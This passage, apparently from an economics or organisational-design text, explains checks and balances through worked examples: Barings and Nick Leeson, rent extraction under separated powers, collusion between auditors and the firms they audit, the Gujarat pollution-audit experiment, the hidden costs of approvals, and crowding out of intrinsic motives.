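Boards show how hard it is to meet Madison's conditions in a company. Outside directors have the means to dismiss a chief executive, but they also need a motive, which Fama and Jensen think reputation provides. Most outside directors manage other organizations. They want to appear expert in controlling decisions, and they look bad if the board fails so badly that another company has to take over the firm. Their independence is less certain, because a company's managers usually nominate them. Fama and Jensen consider this natural where internal controls work well, since managers know which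 outside skills the board lacks. But it also lets a chief executive choose lenient directors. When that happens, Fama and Jensen rely on the threat of a takeover to protect shareholders, but takeovers are slow and expensive.

A charity has no shares for anyone to buy, so it lacks even that protection. Nonprofit boards therefore include few employees as voting members. The members are generally large donors who serve without pay, and having given their own money, they don't want the staff to waste it. The only donation-funded organization Fama and Jensen know of that lacks a donor board with real power is the Roman Catholic Church, whose parish councils only advise. They suggest that features of the priesthood partly take the place of such a board. A celibate priest has no family to enrich, and his training is of little use to other employers, so his future depends on the Church's.

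### One man at both ends of the trade

The collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank, shows what can happen when one person both manages and controls decisions. From 1992 Nick Leeson ran its futures office in Singapore. He was mainly supposed to exploit small differences between the prices of Japanese futures in Singapore and Osaka, which carries little risk because a purchase on one exchange offsets a sale on the other. Instead he bet on which way prices would move and hid his losses in an account numbered 88888.

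He could hide them because he also ran the settlement office. Settlement staff compare the traders' records with the exchange's, enter the gains and losses in the books, and pay what the bank owes. The table compares his position with that of the officer who buys paper.

| Step | Buying paper | Trading at Barings in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The officer proposes a supplier | Leeson chose the trades |
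| Ratification | Her superior approves the contract | London set limits, which he could exceed unseen |
| Implementation | The officer places the orders | Leeson and his traders dealt on the exchange |
| Monitoring | The storekeeper counts the boxes and the accountant checks the bill | Leeson's own settlement staff kept the records |

The hidden losses stood at about £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million a year later and £208 million at the end of 1994. When Barings collapsed in February 1995, they were £827 million, more than the bank could pay, and the Dutch bank ING bought it for £1. A settlement manager who answered to someone else would have had to explain an account with growing losses and no real client. If that had exposed the losses at the end of 1993, Barings would have lost less than 3% of the final amount.

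In the summer of 1994, the bank's internal auditors warned that Leeson could start transactions and then have them settled and recorded on his own instructions. They recommended taking the settlement office away from him, but Barings had not properly done so when it collapsed.

Separating the two offices would not have ensured that anyone had a motive to check Leeson's trades. Managers in London could have refused his requests for hundreds of millions of pounds for deposits at the exchanges, but they kept sending the money without matching it to clients' trades. Leeson appeared to be earning large profits, and profits paid for bonuses across the group. A settlement manager whose own bonus rose with Leeson's reported profits would have had the power to expose him but a financial reason not to investigate.

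Accountants apply the same principle to much smaller sums. Fama and Jensen cite the advice in auditing textbooks that an employee who bills customers should not also receive or record their payments. If she does both, she can pocket a payment and cancel the bill.

### Two officials and one budget

Giving two people access to the same money can make matters worse. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) examined when dividing power between an executive and a legislature helps voters.

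A town needs $3 million a year for services, but its mayor could raise up to $10 million in taxes and divert whatever she does not spend on services. Economists call the diverted money rents, whether she keeps it or it goes to her party. Another term in office is worth $6 million to her. The voters can see what she takes, but they can punish her only by refusing to re-elect her.

This is close to the single-politician case that Persson (2020) uses in *Political Economics II*, a set of lecture slides, to explain how elections restrain rents. If voters insist that the mayor take nothing, she will take all $10 million and leave, because that is worth more to her than another term. If they will re-elect her as long as she takes no more than $4 million, she is just willing to comply, because she also gets another term worth $6 million. So voters lose $4 million even when they use their votes as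 well as possible. Good courts and auditors can reduce the loss by making money harder to divert. If the mayor keeps only 80 cents of every dollar she takes, voters need to allow her only $2.5 million.

Now suppose the town adds a council, and both the mayor and the council can draw on the budget. They share what used to belong to the mayor alone, so each office is worth only $3 million to its holder. Either can take whatever the other leaves in the account. If each takes $3.5 million and the council serves another term, the council gets $6.5 million in total, the same as it would get by grabbing everything the mayor leaves in the account. If the two took any less between them, more would be left and at least one of them would grab it. The voters must therefore accept a loss of $7 million. Persson, Roland and Tabellini called this a "common pool" problem in an earlier version of their work,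 *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), and warned that it can make a separation of powers harmful.

Persson and colleagues solve the problem by giving the two bodies conflicting interests and requiring both to agree on policy. For example, one body can decide on taxes and the other on spending. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) uses a simpler version. In the town, the mayor would set taxes and spending on services, and the council would decide only who received any surplus. The council would keep the whole surplus. The mayor would gain nothing by raising more than $3 million and might lose her office for doing so, so she would leave no surplus.

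| Arrangement | Taxes | Spent on services | Taken by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor alone | $7 million | $3 million | $4 million |
| Mayor and council both draw on the budget | $10 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Mayor sets the budget, council divides any surplus | $3 million | $3 million | $0 |

The last arrangement has as many officials as the second. It works because neither official can profit without the other and the mayor cannot trust the council to share. If she could, they would raise $10 million, spend nothing on services and take $5 million each, which is more than either office is worth. Acemoglu and colleagues call the complete disappearance of rents extreme. In practice, presidents influence how legislatures spend money, and legislatures help set taxes.

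Removing officials' rents can also harm voters. Latin American voters have often approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents, with 72% in favour in Venezuela in 1999, 64% in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009. Acemoglu and colleagues explain this by arguing that checks make politicians "cheaper to buy". A president who can take what he wants from the treasury has little use for a rich family's bribe, but one who gets almost nothing from the office may accept a bribe to abandon the poor voters who elected him. Where the rich are well organized and bribery is common, those voters may prefer a president who takes something for himself but still redistributes income to them.

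The argument resembles Becker and Stigler's case for paying inspectors more than they could earn elsewhere, since in both, a person in a comfortable position is harder to bribe. But an inspector's employer sets her premium at a fixed sum, while an unchecked president decides how much to take. Combining checks with a good salary would be safer where possible.

### Paying people to disagree

The voters in this town know exactly what services cost, but Persson notes that a politician who knows more about costs than the voters do can take more from them. Persson and colleagues found that dividing power under suitable checks also helps voters get information from officials. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) examines the related question of whether an organization that needs information should ask one person for a balanced view or reward two people for arguing opposite sides.

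Suppose the board of a public body must decide whether to expand its paper warehouse, close it or leave it alone. A careful search has a 40% chance of finding good evidence for expanding, and a separate search has the same chance of finding good evidence for closing. If the evidence points only one way, the board will follow it. With evidence on both sides or on neither, the board will leave the warehouse alone. Each search costs $600 worth of effort. The board cannot tell how hard anyone has searched or put a price on a piece of evidence, so it can base rewards only on its final decision.

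A single analyst on a flat salary has no reason to search, so the board offers her a fee if her report leads to a change. Searching one side gives her a 40% chance of earning it. Searching both gives her a 48% chance, since she then earns the fee only if she finds evidence on exactly one side. The second search adds only eight percentage points because it may turn up evidence that cancels what she has already found. To make that search worth $600 of effort, the fee must be $7,500. The board would then pay her an average of $3,600 for $1,200 worth of work.

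The board could instead hire one advocate for expanding and another for closing, and pay each only if her side wins. Each has a 24% chance of winning if she searches and no chance if she doesn't. A fee of $2,500 is enough to make her search, and the board pays an average of $1,200 in total, exactly what the work costs. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the difference would be even greater, because the single analyst's second search would add nothing to her chance of a fee and she would not make it for any fee.

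The single analyst also has a reason to deceive the board, because if she finds evidence on both sides, she earns nothing unless she hides the evidence for one of them. An advocate also wants to hide evidence that hurts her own side, but her opponent is looking for it.

This argument about the supply of evidence may well not be the main reason courts hear a lawyer for each side, since people on trial want someone to defend them regardless. But it applies to many decisions inside organizations. As noted earlier, a buyer who gets a share of the savings and a tester on a salary would quarrel if the purchasing job were split between them. If the head of procurement can hear both sides and has the final say, she may learn things about price and quality from the quarrel that neither would have volunteered.

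The case for advocates depends on the assumption that the board can reward only decisions. If it could recognize good evidence, it could pay one analyst $1,500 for each piece she found, and she would be willing to make both searches for an average of $1,200. Advocates are also less useful when one is much more able than the other, or when the person judging between them has already taken a side.

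### Crown offices in the House of Commons

Madison wanted officials to defend the powers of their own branch. Several decades earlier, Hume had described a government that seemed to survive because its officials did not. The British House of Commons controlled all grants of money, which the king needed to govern. Hume thought the Commons could have taken the Crown's powers one after another by attaching conditions to each grant. The king's veto was no real obstacle, since whatever the two houses passed was sure to become law, and the House of Lords was too weak to resist the Commons alone.

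Hume argued that the interest of the House as a body was "restrained by that of the individuals", since members who hoped for offices or honours from the Crown did not want to ruin it. Other members would defend the constitution out of honesty. The House had 558 members, so if 150 were honest in this sense, the Crown needed another 130 for a majority.

Offices were effective because any gain for the House had to be divided among all its members. Suppose that seizing the Crown's powers would have been worth £1 million a year to the House. Each member's equal share would have been about £1,800. An office worth £2,000 a year would outweigh that share, and the Crown needed to offer such offices only to enough members to block the change. A stake of 1/n, which was too small to stop a member of the equal partnership from harming the firm, was also too small to make a member of the Commons fight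 for the institution's power. Hume thought this preserved the constitution.

The Crown's practice of giving offices to members of the House is hard to call a check in the usual sense, because it neither blocked nor reversed anything. The Crown's formal power to block the House was the veto, which Hume dismissed as little better than a form. The offices fit the definition of an incentive better, because the Crown used them to reward individuals for how they behaved. Still, they produced a balance between two institutions, which is what checks are meant to do.

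Whether the Crown corrupted members of Parliament by giving them offices and honours depends partly on whose agents the members were. If they were agents of their voters, a member who supported a bad tax to become a paymaster sold something that belonged to those voters. Hume's opponents saw it this way. Hume accepted that people might call the Crown's influence "corruption and dependence", but argued that some degree of it was necessary to preserve mixed government. He defended only the use of offices and honours, and thought taking a private bribe was always infamous.

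The distinction has some merit, since everyone could see who held an office, while a bribe was secret. A law of 1707 also required a member who accepted one of many kinds of paid Crown office to give up his seat and stand for election again, so that voters could object. But offices held openly could still persuade members to enlarge the king's powers, as well as to leave them alone. Hume knew this, and wrote that the real question was how much influence the Crown should have. He could give no fixed answer, because the same number of offices might give too much power to an able and ambitious king and too little to a weak one.

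Madison's principles conflict with Hume's arrangement, which worked by loosening the tie between members and their institution. Madison wanted to strengthen that tie. A member who hopes for a post from the king depends on another branch for income, which *The Federalist 51* warns against. The American constitution accordingly forbids members of Congress to hold executive office while they serve.

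### Loyalty to party above office

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes dispute Madison's account of motives, echoing Hume's remark about how far people will go for a party. They argue that American politicians usually have little reason to defend their own branch, because voters choose them for their policies and party, and few voters care whether Congress gains or loses power. Congress and the presidency therefore compete seriously when different parties control them. When one party controls both, its members in Congress tend to help the president.

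Madison relied on officeholders wanting to defend the powers of their own office, and that motive is weaker still in Congress because it has 535 voting members. A senator who defies a president of her own party to protect the powers of Congress may lose the party's support in her next election. She bears all of that loss but gets only a tiny share of whatever power she saves. The president, who shares the office with no one, has a much stronger reason to defend it. The motive should thus be strong in offices that one person holds and weak in large assemblies, much as Hume found in the Commons.

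In *The Federalist 51*, Madison expected the United States to contain so many interests and sects that a majority could seldom unite for an unjust purpose. That was reasonable before national parties existed, but parties now bring many interests together under one label in every branch at once.

Despite party loyalty, members of a president's own party sometimes block him. In 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, asked Congress for the power to appoint up to six additional Supreme Court judges, after the court had struck down several of his laws. Democrats held about three-quarters of the Senate, yet it voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which killed it. The vote is weaker evidence that senators block a president out of loyalty to their office, since they were protecting the court's independence and many of them had other quarrels with Roosevelt.

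A second reply is that although parties supply the motive, separate offices still supply the means. An opposition party that wins one chamber of Congress can investigate a president and refuse money, which it could not do if a single election gave the winner everything. But this check depends on who won the last election, and it may be missing when one party is strongest. Levinson and Pildes propose giving the minority party some powers of its own under one-party government, such as the power to investigate. Similarly, in Britain, a member of the opposition by convention chairs the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending.

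Voters might also give legislators a motive that does not depend on loyalty to Congress. *Complementary Constraints* (Nzelibe and Stephenson, 2010) considers voters who can see how a policy turned out and who supported it, but not whether a politician was biased. If voters suspect that a president who can start a war alone is too fond of war, their best response is to punish a failed war harshly and give little credit for a successful one. This response is crude because it deters an unbiased president from some wars worth fighting and fails to deter a very biased one from some that are not.

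If Congress must also approve, voters can reward or punish legislators as well as the president. Legislators who fear for their seats will reject some bad proposals, so voters need not treat the president so unevenly. Nzelibe and Stephenson argue that voters do better still if the president may ask for approval but does not have to. Voters can then judge a president who acted alone more severely than one who asked first. Nzelibe and Stephenson acknowledge a drawback, which is that voters may lose track of whom to blame as more people take part in a decision.

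This reply depends on how independent the legislature is. If most members share the president's bias, or depend on voters who do, they will approve nearly everything, and other voters will learn very little from their approval. The reply is stronger where legislators face different electorates from the president's, which is one reason Madison wanted the branches to be elected in different ways.

Organizations without political parties can have the same difficulty. An auditor may owe her career to the manager whose accounts she examines, or share a bonus pool with him, as many people at Barings did with Leeson. She is independent on the organization chart, but her interests lie with the person she is meant to restrain. To find out whether she is a real check, it helps to ask who decides her next promotion and what she would lose by reporting him.

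The number of people who hold a check also matters. Fama and Jensen prefer to give the top-level powers to a board, because a chief executive will find it harder to make a private deal with ten directors than with one. But each of the ten also has less reason to propose an unpleasant inquiry, because they all share the credit if it succeeds and the proposer makes an enemy if it fails. A large organization can reduce this problem by making one named director responsible for the audit while the whole board keeps the power of dismissal.

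## How checks fail: collusion, capture and delay

The director responsible for audit and the storekeeper who counts the boxes are agents too. Each may gain more from a private bargain with the person she is supposed to check than from reporting him. Economists call such a bargain collusion, and they call it capture when a checker comes to serve the people she checks.

### The price of an honest report

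Jean Tirole's 1986 model of collusion has a principal, an agent, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. The agent knows how easy the work is and how hard he tries, while the principal sees only the result. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the work was easy. She can hide proof but cannot forge it, so when she reports nothing, the principal cannot tell whether she found nothing or is hiding what she found.

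Suppose a public body pays a contractor a fixed fee to run its paper warehouse. The job costs him $400,000 in an easy year and $500,000 in a hard one, and half of all years are easy. The body needs the warehouse to stay open, so it pays $500,000 every year, and the contractor keeps $100,000 in the easy ones. The body also has an auditor, who earns $80,000 and has other duties. In half of the easy years, or one year in four, she finds proof that the job cost only $400,000. When she reports the proof, the body cuts the fee to that amount. If she always reported it for no extra pay, the body would save an average of $25,000 a year.

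But the contractor would pay up to $100,000 to keep the proof hidden. The body must therefore promise the auditor at least $100,000 for the proof, since with any smaller reward she and the contractor could both gain by hiding it. A tenth of the saving, the auditor's reward in an earlier example, is far too little. A $100,000 reward leaves the contractor no profitable bribe to offer, but it also gives the auditor everything the body saves.

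The body can get the money back by lowering her basic salary. At $55,000 a year plus $100,000 for each proof, she still averages $80,000, and the body keeps the $25,000. But she earns $55,000 in most years and $155,000 in the others. Tirole assumed that the supervisor dislikes this risk, and *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract in his model as a trade-off between preventing collusion and insuring her. If she wants another $8,000 a year to accept the risk, the body saves $17,000 instead of $25,000. Even though nobody has paid a bribe, the possibility of bribery then costs the body $8,000 a year.

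Many auditors could not accept a pay cut of almost a third. If the salary has to stay at $80,000, the auditor's proof saves the body money only when bribes are worth less to her than they cost the contractor. This may happen because he can't safely hand over cash, so he might instead give her cousin a job or invite her to a conference in a warm country. If each dollar he spends is worth 60 cents to her, a reward of $60,000 is enough to keep her honest.

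| Value to the auditor of each dollar the contractor spends | Reward needed for each proof | Body's saving on each proof | Average saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $0.80 | $80,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| $0.60 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| $0.20 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |

An organization can make favours harder to deliver by banning gifts and stopping auditors from taking jobs with firms they have audited. Moving auditors to new clients every few years also helps, because people who collude can't sue each other for breaking a promise and have to rely on trust, which takes time to build.

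Another approach is to reduce what the contractor stands to lose. Laffont and Tirole conclude in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* that organizations respond to the threat of capture by lowering the stakes, which can mean giving regulated firms weaker incentives. For example, the body could reimburse most of the contractor's costs and let him keep only 30 cents of each dollar he saves. He would then gain $30,000 in an easy year, so a reward of $30,000 would keep the auditor honest. But the contractor would have less reason to save, so the warehouse would probably cost more to run.

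Rewarding an auditor for proof is dangerous if she can invent it. In a hard year, a false report would cost the contractor $100,000, so the auditor could demand money for not filing one. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) find that the best design may allow some bribery but never extortion. A bribe still penalizes someone who has behaved badly, while extortion penalizes someone who has behaved well and so weakens the incentive to behave well. They recommend making evidence harder to manipulate. For instance, the body might require the contractor's original invoices rather than accept the auditor's opinion alone.

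The contractor could also pay the auditor in advance not to inspect, leaving no proof to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) argue in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* that the principal can ignore this danger if inspections are cheap and likely to find proof.

### Two auditors instead of one

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that dividing the supervisor's job among self-interested regulators can make collusion cheaper to prevent. As a simplified example, suppose the contractor is hiding two savings, one on rent and one on transport. If the body discovers either one, it will go through his accounts and find most of the other. Keeping both hidden is therefore worth $80,000 to him, but keeping only one hidden is worth $20,000.

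A single auditor with proof of both savings could charge up to $80,000 for her silence, so the body would have to offer her that much to report them. The body could instead have one auditor examine rent and another examine transport, with neither knowing what the other has found. Silence about the rent is worth $60,000 to the contractor if the transport saving also stays hidden, but only $20,000 if that saving is revealed. An auditor who wants to be sure the contractor will accept can therefore ask for no more than $20,000. The body can keep both auditors honest by offering each of them $20,000, or $40,000 in total.

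Laffont and Martimort state that the result depends on the auditors making only offers that the contractor is sure to accept. A bolder auditor might ask for $60,000 and risk a refusal. The advantage disappears if the two auditors agree to keep quiet, which is more likely if they share an office. The body also has to pay a second salary. Using a related model in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) found that having two regulators reduces a firm's rent but also reduces efficiency. If each official can block the whole contract, dividing the power may just mean the contractor has to pay two bribes.

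### Officials who become cheaper to buy

Checks that strip presidents of their rents can make them cheaper to bribe. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a poor majority elects a president who cares partly about the poor and partly about his own money. A rich minority wants to pay less to the poor, and with probability q it is organized well enough to offer the president a bribe.

Suppose taxes raise $100 million, and the president's enjoyment of money rises with its square root, so his first million means much more to him than his twentieth. Without checks, he might keep $20 million and give the poor $80 million. He stops there because he then values another dollar for the poor as much as another dollar for himself. To make him take a dollar from the poor, the rich would have to pay him at least a dollar, so they would gain nothing by bribing him.

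Under checks, the president leaves no surplus to take as rents, for the same reason as the mayor in the earlier example, and gives the poor the full $100 million. Without rents, he is very tempted by a bribe. For $20 million, the rich can get him to move $40 million from the poor to them. The poor then receive $60 million, which is $20 million less than an unchecked president would have given them. With checks, they receive an average of 100 − 40q million dollars, so they do better without checks if q is above 50%.

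The table also includes a greedier president, who would keep $60 million without checks. With checks, the rich can buy all of the redistribution from him for about $42 million.

| | President who cares more about the poor | Greedier president |
|---|---|---|
| Poor receive without checks | $80 million | $40 million |
| Poor receive with checks and no bribe | $100 million | $100 million |
| Poor receive with checks and a bribe | $60 million | $0 |
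| Poor prefer no checks if the chance of a bribe is above | 50% | 60% |

Good courts make checks more attractive to voters. If the rich are organized 80% of the time but honest judges stop half of their attempts at bribery, the chance of a bribe falls to 40%, and voters in both cases keep the checks. Greater inequality makes checks less attractive in one version of the model, because the poor then have more redistribution to lose. A larger tax base, such as an oil industry, can have the same effect. Being better at bribery can also hurt the rich, because voters who expect bribes will remove the checks that make bribery profitable.

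Acemoglu and colleagues support the model with three cases in which voters had seen presidents promise redistribution and then abandon it. In Ecuador, Abdalá Bucaram won the 1996 election by promising redistribution, reversed course, and lost office within a year, after street protests. Rafael Correa took office in 2007 after telling supporters that they had "won the elections, but not power", which he said belonged to banks, the old parties and their allies in the media. He told the congress that his government was not for sale. That April, 82% of voters backed a convention to write a new constitution, and the convention's first act was to dissolve the congress.

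In Venezuela, two parties had shared power under a pact made in 1958. Carlos Andrés Pérez won the presidency and then introduced free-market reforms he had not promised. Hugo Chávez, elected in 1998, said he wanted to replace a democracy that served only "the oligarchical sectors". After voters approved his constitution, a 2004 law enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32. Five judges resigned in protest, which let Chávez nominate 17.

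Bolivians forced out President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada in 2003 and elected Evo Morales two years later. Morales's party wanted a single-chamber legislature and unlimited re-election, but it got neither because it lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to control the constitutional assembly. The share of Bolivians satisfied with their democracy rose from 24% in 2005 to 50% in 2009, when voters approved the new constitution.

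These cases show that many voters feared a rich elite would capture their politicians. They are weaker evidence that voters wanted presidents to have rents as protection against bribery. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that none of the three presidents expressed this idea. A president who wants more power has a reason to call the legislature corrupt, whether or not it is. Voters may also have approved the constitutions because they liked the presidents' other policies. The 2011 version of the paper adds survey evidence on voters' attitudes in Latin America that fits the model. But the model covers only one term, so it leaves out the risk that an unchecked president will prevent voters from restoring the checks later.

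Organizations face a similar danger when a new control takes away an official's perks and a supplier is ready to replace them. A head of procurement who can no longer travel in comfort at the organization's expense may find a supplier's invitation harder to refuse. But removing the control would help only if she cared about the organization to some extent, because if she cared only about money, she would take both the travel and the bribe. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly note that if politicians cared only about money, poor voters would never want to remove checks.

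### Auditors chosen by the firms they audit

A firm that hires and pays its own auditor can legally reward leniency by hiring her again, so it does not need to offer a secret bribe. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. This suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

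Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for new rules in 2009 and 2010. The reform combined four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
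- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the engineers. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

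Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants still under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
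|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules lowered that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Of the 34 audit firms active in 2010, 15 worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so better auditors do not explain the change.

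The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly through cleaner waste water, but the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit could expect a letter, and their pollution changed little.

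The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants received them as a package. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus helped, though Duflo and colleagues did not randomize it separately. Higher pay alone probably would not have worked. The new fee was 21,000 rupees more than the usual price, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000 rupees, so an auditor could have made more by taking the fee and inventing the readings.

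The changes also seem to depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with some repeat visits. If the researchers had assigned auditors without repeat visits, a plant could have paid its auditor in cash with little risk. In Tirole's terms, random assignment removed the plant's cheapest way of rewarding the auditor, while the visits and the bonus raised the bribe needed to keep her silent.

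Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, using rough estimates of the harm from pollution. They warn that the results might weaken over a longer period if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

### What honest checks cost

An honest check can also do harm by slowing down or preventing useful work. The start-up investor Paul Graham (2008) argues that organizations add checks after disasters and almost never consider the harm those checks do. For example, after a supplier goes bankrupt, a company may require every bidder to prove that it is solvent. The company can see how much time its staff spend on the paperwork, but it doesn't see when an excellent small supplier decides that bidding is too much trouble.

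Graham cites the software entrepreneur Joel Spolsky, who said that managers in most companies could buy software costing up to about $1,000 without approval. Above that, a committee usually had to approve the purchase, and this process was so expensive for sellers that they saw no point in charging less than $50,000. The committees were meant to save money, but they raised the price tenfold for a product that might otherwise have sold for $5,000.

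A calculation shows how useful checks can become harmful. Suppose a department receives 100 proposals a year. Eighty are good and would earn $10,000 each, while 20 are bad and would lose $50,000 each. Several managers, judging independently, must each approve every proposal. Each manager approves 90% of the good proposals that reach her and 30% of the bad ones.

| Managers who must approve | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Net gain |
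|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | –$200,000 |
| 1 | 72 | 6 | $420,000 |
| 2 | 64.8 | 1.8 | $558,000 |
| 3 | 58.3 | 0.5 | $556,000 |
| 5 | 47.2 | 0.05 | $470,000 |

The department does best with two managers, even before counting their time. A third manager would prevent about $63,000 of losses and could produce a list of the bad proposals she had stopped. She would also block good proposals worth about $65,000, but nobody would know what those proposals would have earned. If each approval takes a week, five managers delay every proposal they approve by more than a month.

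The managers may also reject good proposals to protect themselves. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of earning $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $200,000, for an average gain of $70,000. If the manager who approves it gets the blame when it fails and no credit when it succeeds, she is safer refusing it. Asking for another report is safer still, because it delays the decision without making her responsible for a refusal. Her employer could correct this by judging her on everything she approves and refuses over several years, but it would need to learn how the refused projects would have turned out.

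Checks can also drive away the people who most want to get things done. Graham describes three programmers who sold their start-up to a large company. They had been able to release new code immediately, but under the new owner a release took at least two weeks. All three said they would have given up 10% of the sale price to work as they had before. Graham believes letting them do so would have been perfectly safe. But he was judging three programmers he admired, and a company would find it much harder to know whether the same was true of every programmer it employs.

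Some of Graham's larger claims are doubtful. He says the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law that tightened checks on public companies, practically destroyed the market for new share listings, but listings had already fallen sharply after technology shares crashed in 2000. Software sellers may also charge large companies more simply because those companies can afford it.

The main objection to his argument is that the disasters checks prevent are as hard to see as the suppliers they discourage. If an independent settlement manager had stopped Leeson early, nobody would have known that she had saved Barings from losing £827 million. If the chance of such a loss was only one in 1,000 each year, it would have been worth paying up to £827,000 a year to prevent it, even though she would have looked like an unnecessary expense in 999 years out of 1,000.

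Organizations can have too many checks after a scandal and too few after a long quiet period. Graham proposes that anyone who wants to add a check should have to explain its cost as well as its benefit. Organizations could also require anyone who wants to remove a check to estimate the losses it may be preventing.

Inspecting a sample of decisions afterwards is often cheaper than approving every one in advance. The engineers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings, and no auditor had to wait for them before filing a report. A company could likewise let managers buy $5,000 software without a committee and examine one purchase in five. This works for losses the company can absorb and mistakes it can correct. It would not have been enough at Barings, which needed to stop the trades before the losses exceeded its capital.

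## Whether rewards and controls change motives and who applies

Rewards and controls can change people's motives, which the calculations so far have treated as fixed. A purchasing officer who has always bought carefully may care less about her work once somebody starts inspecting every order. Economists call it crowding out when rewards, penalties or controls weaken a person's willingness to act well. Rules can also change who works for an organization, since people choose employers partly by what they pay and how they treat their staff.

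### The case against designing for knaves

Hume thought it prudent to design a constitution as if everyone were a knave, though he knew that most people are not. *Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) argues that this approach may make more people behave like knaves. Many people pay their taxes and obey the law partly because they think they should. Strict rules can make them feel that they no longer decide for themselves how to behave and that nobody recognizes their good intentions, and some then stop making the effort.

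The economist Samuel Bowles traces the disagreement to an assumption he calls separability, that a reward does not affect people's other motives. Suppose that pride in her work leads the officer to spend five hours a week comparing prices, and that a bonus would lead someone with no such pride to spend three. If the two motives add up, she will spend eight hours once she has the bonus. If the bonus reduces the effect of her pride to one hour, she will spend only four, one hour less than before the bonus. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, reviewed 41 experiments and found that separability commonly failed. Incentives strengthened ethical motives in a few of the experiments but weakened them in most.

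Crowding out alone does not make a reward or control a mistake. If the bonus had cut the time the officer spent out of pride from five hours to four, she would still have spent seven hours in total comparing prices. Frey's argument holds only if the loss of goodwill is larger than the gain from the rule.

Frey and his colleagues support it with tax records from the 26 Swiss cantons for 1965, 1970 and 1978. About a third of the cantons let citizens decide a great deal directly, through meetings, referendums and initiatives. After allowing for audits, penalties, tax rates and incomes, Frey and his colleagues estimate that the share of income taxpayers concealed in these cantons was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons. In the third with the least direct democracy, the share was four points above average. Residents who trust one another might both hold more referendums and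 conceal less income, so the comparison cannot show that the referendums reduced evasion.

It is also weak evidence against checks on officials. A referendum lets citizens overturn their representatives' decisions, so the Swiss constitutions that place the most trust in citizens also restrain politicians most. Frey himself says in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (Frey, 2002) that a workable constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation while still conveying trust.

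### Fines at day-care centres

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known experiment on crowding out, run in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the child. After counting late pick-ups for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six centres chosen at random. Parents who came ten minutes late or more paid 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

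| Average late pick-ups per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness at the fined centres rose from roughly one pick-up in 20 to one in ten, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Bowles thinks the fine turned lateness from a discourtesy to the teacher into something parents could buy. The fine was also low. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

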